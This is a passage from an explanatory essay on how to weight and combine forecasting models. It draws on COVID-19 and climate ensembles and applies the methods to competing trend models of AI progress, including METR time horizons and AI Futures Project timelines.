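In that test, learned weights improved forecasts of deaths but worsened forecasts of cases. Ray and colleagues think the main reason is that deaths follow cases, so good death models could use case counts to predict turns. Those models stayed good for months, which made past accuracy a useful guide to future accuracy. Nothing comparable gave early warning of changes in cases, and the ranking of case models kept changing.

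In July 2021, for example, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub to predict the rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. Its score was the best by a wide margin, so its weight rose. It then predicted more growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it was the worst model. The same thing happened to JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022, when its weight rose just as its performance collapsed.

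Weighting AI trend models by their recent record is risky, because a steep curve that has just predicted an acceleration correctly will score best whether or not the acceleration continues.

### Near-duplicate models

Equal weights assume that each model is a separate opinion, but climate models often share code and assumptions. Treating every version as a separate model gives extra influence to whichever approach has been copied most. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, correct for this with the formula

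$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}.$$

$D_i$ is the distance between model $i$ and the observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between models $i$ and $j$. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set how strongly each kind of distance affects the weight. The numerator is larger for models that agree better with the data. The denominator is roughly the number of near-copies of model $i$, including itself, so ten identical models each get a tenth of the weight that one would get alone.

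Knutti and colleagues applied the scheme to Arctic sea ice and temperature and concluded that, for some questions at least, treating all models equally is "meaningless". They tested it by treating one model's output as the real climate and checking how well the others, once weighted, predicted it. This can test projections decades ahead without waiting for the outcome, but it can't reveal an error that all the models share. The analyst also still has to make the difficult choice of which observations are relevant, since $D_i$ depends on it.

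Bayesian averaging has a similar weakness. In the eight-model example, Model 4 has 18% of the weight after 15 observations. If the analyst adds nine exact copies of it and again gives every model the same prior probability, the ten identical models together get 69% of the weight without any new evidence. Yao and colleagues found that adding copies made the Bayesian forecast worse. Stacking doesn't have this problem, because a copy adds nothing to the range of possible mixtures. Bayesian averaging can avoid it too if the analyst divides one prior probability among similar models.

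The weights also need care when averaging AI trend models. Five of the eight curves that Epoch AI tested always accelerate, so weighting all eight equally would give continuous acceleration a probability of more than 60% before anyone looked at the data. That probability comes from the number of accelerating curves in the set and isn't evidence of how likely acceleration is.

### When does averaging fail?

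Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If $N$ forecasts each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their simple average has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

Averaging ten forecasts cuts the typical error by 68% if their errors are independent, but by only 9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of forecasts would cut it by only 11%. Averaging can also do worse than the better forecast alone. If the correlation in the two-forecast example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, equal weights give a variance of 1.15, compared with 1 for the better forecast.

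Combining forecasts of COVID-19 cases could not remove an error the models had in common. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* and found that the models generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. As the winter wave began in November 2020, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the Hub ensemble's 95% intervals, even one week ahead. After repeated failures of this kind, the CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

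The ensemble's case forecasts were still among the most reliable in the United States, and *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that an Australian ensemble consistently beat its component models. But an ensemble that beats other models may not beat a simple baseline. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, a study planned in advance, the case ensemble failed to beat a no-change baseline three and four weeks ahead.

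AI forecasters have also made the same errors as one another. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated progress since early 2025, so an average of those forecasts would also have been too low.

Averaging can also fail because the list of candidates is poor. In the eight-model example, equal weights on the full list did far worse than Model 3 alone. Wang and colleagues describe a remedy in which forecasters drop any forecast that does worse than a naive benchmark, then avoid pairs whose errors are highly correlated. But screening can't supply a missing candidate. If the true mean in the example were 9.4, the best mixture would put all its weight on Model 8 and still be too low. None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, so no set of weights on them could give a plateau a realistic probability.

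A final problem is that a model's track record may cover a much shorter range than the forecast. In the US data on deaths, 11 models beat the no-change baseline one week ahead, but 19 did so four weeks ahead. A forecaster who rejected every model that lost to the baseline at one week would have excluded several that were useful at four. Ray and colleagues found no substantial gain from using separate weights for each of the four weeks, so this problem may be small over such a short range, but it is likely to grow over longer ones. The two teams that forecast deaths in all 50 states 20 weeks ahead had errors about three to four times as large as at one week, mostly because they had underestimated how far deaths could rise.

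AI forecasting models are tested over six months but used to predict several years ahead. In Epoch AI's six-month tests, a curve scores well mainly by matching the current pace of progress, so a good score gives little reason to trust the curve's shape in 2030.

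## How should the competing AI trend models be weighted?

AI forecasters have mostly set their weights by judgement, because six-month tests can't show how much weight a curve should get in 2030. In the time-horizon method behind *AI 2027*, Lifland gave 45% to constant doubling times, 45% to shrinking ones and 10% to lengthening ones, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for giving so much weight to shrinking doubling times. First, METR's data gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months over the whole record, though the faster figure was based on few AIs. Second, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller, at least for people, than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They also made an argument about the delay between training and release, but later withdrew it as mistaken. The two main reasons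 support taking shrinking doubling times seriously, but they don't justify a weight of 45% over 30% or 60%.

### Adjusting a model's forecast afterwards

Forecasters have also used judgement to change the date that came out of their models:

| Forecaster | Made | Model's median | Adjusted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
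| FutureSearch | April 2025 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |

The first three rows are for a superhuman coder and the last is for an Automated Coder. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland attributes the later shift mostly to unknown errors in the model and to the possibility that training data will be scarcer than modeled. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo mostly went with the same model, even though it clashed with his intuition.

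Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, adjusted probabilities instead of a date. When AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in August 2026, the model with Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that the Automated Coder comes after January 2035 or never.

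The case for such adjustments is that a simulation's error bars cover only the uncertainty its developers put into it, which leaves out the chance of bugs. Lifland's first adjustment looked good within weeks, when corrections in May 2025 moved the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030, close to what Lifland had chosen by judgement.

But an unknown error can make a forecast either too early or too late, and the next surprise moved the forecasts earlier. Lifland had lengthened his forecast again in August 2026, by less than before. Three months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and his colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. This AI would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, and in their model it comes after the Automated Coder. In August even Kokotajlo,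 the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast could be wrong too, but if it is right, Lifland's last two adjustments both made his forecast less accurate.

There is still a decent argument for lengthening the forecast, because a step missing from a sequence usually adds time. But models can also omit factors that would speed up progress. Lifland shortened the forecast for the period after the Automated Coder because the model omits automated research on chips and automated chip production. Allowances for missing steps can also accumulate. The benchmarks-and-gaps model already included 5.5 months for unforeseen gaps when Lifland added more than a year.

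Lifland's adjustment has two parts, a shortage of data and "unknown errors". Someone could add the data shortage to the model and check it, but unknown errors can't be checked this way, so they seem a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it, unless past errors have clearly tended in one direction.

### A worked mixture

The four trend models from early 2026 show how much the choice of weights matters. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives central dates and 95% intervals for when the linear, quadratic and power-law models reach a 125-year horizon, and finds that the saturating model almost never does. If we treat the dates as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the interval's width, we can work out each model's chance of reaching that horizon by a date $t$. The combined probability is then

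$$P(T \le t) = \sum_k w_k\,P_k(T \le t),$$

where $T$ is the date of crossing and $w_k$ is the weight on model $k$. The last two columns below use different weights. One gives each of the four models a quarter. The other gives a third each to constant growth, accelerating growth and levelling off, so the quadratic and the power law share a third.

| By the end of | Linear | Quadratic | Power law | Saturating | Four equal models | Three equal kinds |
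|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0% | 52% | 33% | 0% | 21% | 14% |
| 2030 | 0.5% | 87% | 70% | 0% | 39% | 26% |
| 2031 | 18% | 99% | 93% | 0% | 52% | 38% |
| 2032 | 78% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 69% | 59% |
| 2033 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 66% |

These numbers illustrate the method and are not a current forecast, because the fits stop at GPT-5.2, before METR's November update. The normal approximation is also rough, because the intervals for the two accelerating curves extend further toward later dates than toward earlier ones.

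Leave-one-out scores are a weak test of a trend, so they are a poor basis for near-certainty about 2030. Using them directly to set the weights would produce that near-certainty. The models' scores differ by up to about 6 points, and under the usual weighting formula, a curve 6 points behind the leader would get one four-hundredth of the leader's weight. The reanalysis concludes that "your priors rule here."

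The gap between 39% and 26% comes entirely from whether the quadratic and the power law count as two models or one. Both express the idea that growth is accelerating, and the reanalysis calls its choice of the quadratic somewhat arbitrary. Equal weights on the quadratic, linear and saturating models would give 29% by the end of 2030. Adding the power law as a fourth equally weighted model raises this to 39% without any new evidence about AI. The reanalysis sensibly avoids this in one example, where someone who believes in accelerating growth splits that belief 50–50 between the two curves.

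Grouping doesn't remove judgement, because someone has to choose the groups. A forecaster could give half the weight to the saturating curve and half to the three that grow without limit. This also gives 26% by the end of 2030, but the probability of ever crossing would be 50% instead of 67%. If we use *AI 2027*'s weights and count lengthening doublings as saturation, Lifland's give 36% and Jurkovic's 32%. (The match is loose, since those weights described growth before any speed-up from AI research.)

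The saturating column has zeros because the fitted curve levels off so early that it almost never crosses. However, early data provide very little evidence about where a ceiling would be. If half the weight on saturation went to ceilings far above 125 years, and those curves crossed on the same schedule as the accelerating ones, the grouped forecast for the end of 2030 would rise from 26% to 39%. A forecaster who expects a ceiling therefore also needs to estimate its height.

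### Why not average the dates?

The three dates in the reanalysis average to about the end of 2030. Reporting that date would suggest an even chance of crossing by then, but the combined probability is only 39% or 26%, because the average leaves out the saturating model, which gives no date. Assigning that model an arbitrary date doesn't help, because the average then depends on the date chosen. It is 2048 with a date of 2100 and 2073 with a date of 2200.

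Combining probabilities avoids this problem because "never" counts as zero in every row. The combined forecast still has a median as long as less than half the weight is on "never". The median is around November 2031 with four equally weighted models and around July 2032 with three equally weighted kinds of model.

The second of these medians is the linear model's own central date. By then the accelerating curves have almost certainly crossed the threshold and the saturating one never will, so the overall probability reaches 50% when the linear model's does. Moving the quadratic two years earlier would hardly change the median. Reporting only a median can therefore hide a large disagreement about how soon the milestone could arrive, so it is better to report the probability for each of several years.

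### Weights for the next year and the next decade

For a forecast one year ahead, the current pace of progress matters much more than the shape of the curve. The horizon grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months and 3.3-fold if it doubles every 7. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before, the horizon after a year is only about 1.3 times what it would be with a constant doubling time. Recent predictive success is good evidence about pace, so it should get the most weight here. Causes matter less over a year unless one of them is about to limit progress, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over that period.

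Over ten years this reverses, because limits on money, chips and staff matter more. Even *AI 2027* assumed that growth in compute would halve from 2029, because developers would struggle to keep raising investment at the same rate.

The obvious way to do this, with one set of weights for near dates and another for distant ones, can produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is impressed by recent acceleration and, for 2030, puts 80% on the accelerating curves and 20% on the linear one. The chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is then 63%. For 2032, the same forecaster worries about limits and puts 20% on acceleration, 30% on the linear curve and 50% on saturation, which gives a 43% chance by the end of 2032. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that has happened by the end of 2030 has also happened by the end of 2032.

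The solution is to put fixed weights on entire future trajectories, including some in which the pace of progress changes. For example, if the present pace has a 15% chance of ending in any given year, it has an 85% chance of lasting one year, a 44% chance of lasting five and a 20% chance of lasting ten. The present pace then has less influence on forecasts for later years, as it should, and the probability of having crossed a threshold never falls over time.

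Lifland made a change of this kind in May 2025. Originally, the doubling time in each simulation run either shrank from the start or never shrank. In the revised model, it shrinks from the start in 25% of runs, and the other runs become more likely to switch to shrinking doubling times as the time horizon grows. Lifland made this change because he thinks the arguments for acceleration are stronger for long tasks. It moved the time-horizon model's median forecast five months later.

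Slower growth in inputs also makes forecasts of later dates less precise. AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that the forecast might become less certain if progress disappoints. The remaining progress would then fall in years when compute and staff grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed would produce a wider range of dates.

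### Models nobody has written down

All these weights add up to 100% across the listed models, which leaves nothing for the possibility that the right model isn't listed. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, but Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit the same evidence and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which proposed that every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Darwin apparently did not consider that children might resemble their parents because both grew from the same inherited material.

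Some philosophers reply that modern science has far more people looking for alternatives than Victorian biology did. This reply applies poorly to AI forecasting, where a few small groups build most of the models and borrow one another's inputs. Before 2024, nobody seems to have published a trend model with a separate line for reasoning AIs, although that model later scored best on three of Epoch AI's four measures.

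One way to allow for missing models is to reserve a share of the probability for them. With 20% in reserve, the grouped forecast for the end of 2030 becomes

$$0.8 \times 26\% + 0.2 \times x,$$

where $x$ is the chance of crossing if none of the listed models is right. Nobody knows $x$, so all we can say is that the total lies between 21% and 41%. That may be the honest answer. A reserve matters more where the listed models give almost no chance. They put the probability of crossing by the end of 2027 at about 0.5%, and a reserve of 20% with $x$ at only 5% nearly triples that.

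There is little evidence on how much probability to reserve for models not listed here. METR's record begins with GPT-2 in 2019 and contains one obvious break that forecasters hadn't predicted. One surprise in seven years suggests a slightly better than even chance of another within five years. But half would be too much to reserve, because the listed models can still be useful after some surprises. For example, a quadratic can follow a sudden speed-up for a while.

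The other way is to widen each model's error bars to match how wrong similar forecasts have been. Under the random walk from technology forecasting, with a shock of half a doubling each quarter and three years of data to estimate the pace, the typical error five years ahead is 3.7 doublings. The linear model's forecast for the end of 2030 is 4.3 doublings short of 125 years, so the wider error bars raise its chance of having reached 125 years by then from 0.5% to 12%.

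Wider error bars allow for a pace that drifts, and a forecaster can estimate them from past misses, so they are the better choice for forecasts a year or two ahead. They can't correct for a model that puts a ceiling in the wrong place, so a forecaster needs a reserve for that. Using both in full would count some surprises twice, because past misses already include those caused by the arrival of reasoning AIs.

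A reserve is also useful when all the listed models fail together. In August 2026, AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating what an Automated Coder would require, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. It combined them in a weighted mix, with the most weight on the last. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the three estimates represented largely the same opinion, because the rest of the model was the same each time and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before choosing some parameters. In November, it turned out that the whole model had assigned a probability below 4% to the acceleration implied by METR's assessment.

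Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs that matched the new evidence. In the runs where progress was 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date. Extending the recent trend in research taste, with no further speed-up from automation, gave July or September 2027.

Filtering runs is a legitimate Bayesian update if the truth is among them. But when so few survive, they may match the evidence for the wrong reason. In the typical surviving run, AIs already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If a forecaster had reserved 10% probability for models not on the list, and thought such an acceleration had a 20% chance on average under those models, observing it would have raised the 10% to 36%. The 20% is a guess, but the reserve should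 grow, because a result that was unlikely under every listed model should reduce confidence in the list.

### What would shift the weights?

Forecasters can make it harder to explain away results later by writing down in advance which ones would change the weights. The thresholds below start from a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months in late 2026. Most are calculated from the competing models, but the exact cutoffs are partly a matter of judgment.

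| Story | Gains weight if | Loses weight if |
|---|---|---|
| Growing inputs | Compute growth falls below twofold a year and the doubling time passes 5 months | Compute growth falls that far and the doubling time stays under 4 months |
| One-time gain from reasoning training | The horizon grows less than sixfold in a year | It grows more than sixfold in both 2027 and 2028 |
| AI speeds up AI research | A repeat of METR's assessment finds progress at 3 times the old rate | The repeat finds 1.3 times or less |
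| Longer tasks become relatively easier | Beyond 30 hours, each doubling of task length adds at most half the usual difficulty | Each doubling adds the usual difficulty or more |
| A ceiling is coming | The horizon less than doubles in a year while compute still triples | The horizon grows more than sixfold |

The horizon would reach about 400 hours in a year at the present pace, or 130 hours if it returned to the old pace of doubling every 7 months. The sixfold line, at roughly 230 hours, is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. If each measurement has an error of half a doubling, a result of 130 hours favours the old pace by about 14 to 1, and a forecaster who started undecided would then give the old pace a 93% probability. A result near 230 hours should not change anyone's probabilities.

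The threshold for AI-driven research has a precedent in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra describes the policy's "dramatic acceleration" level, which Anthropic reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this level, and Cotra thinks, based on METR's figures, that it already has.

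Crossing that line is good evidence that AI is helping, but it doesn't show whether the help is a self-reinforcing loop or a one-time increase. Telling them apart requires a second measurement. Even then, a reading of 2.2 wouldn't settle the question, because METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Using the same method both times would help, because some of the errors would cancel.

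Time horizons are much less useful for detecting shrinking doubling times, because it takes about two years to tell them from constant ones. By then, even at the present pace, the horizon would be about two years of full-time work, and METR can't time people on tasks that long.

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, is a better candidate because experiments can still measure it. AI Futures Project's simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028.

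Forecasters disagree widely about current uplift. A METR study put it at only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the forecast date of the Automated Coder by only a year, while a doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 delays it by 21 months. The growth between two trials is therefore more informative than either result alone. With Kokotajlo's numbers, uplift should be above 6 by August 2027. If it has only reached 3 by then, the part above 1 is taking a year to double.

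Most of these measurements cover coding, so they don't show whether progress carries over to work that a computer can't check. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Suppose that by late 2027 the time horizon on coding tasks has grown tenfold, but METR's staff still find no AI-designed evaluation useful. A forecaster should then keep the fast trend for coding and give less weight to any explanation in which the same trend soon automates research.
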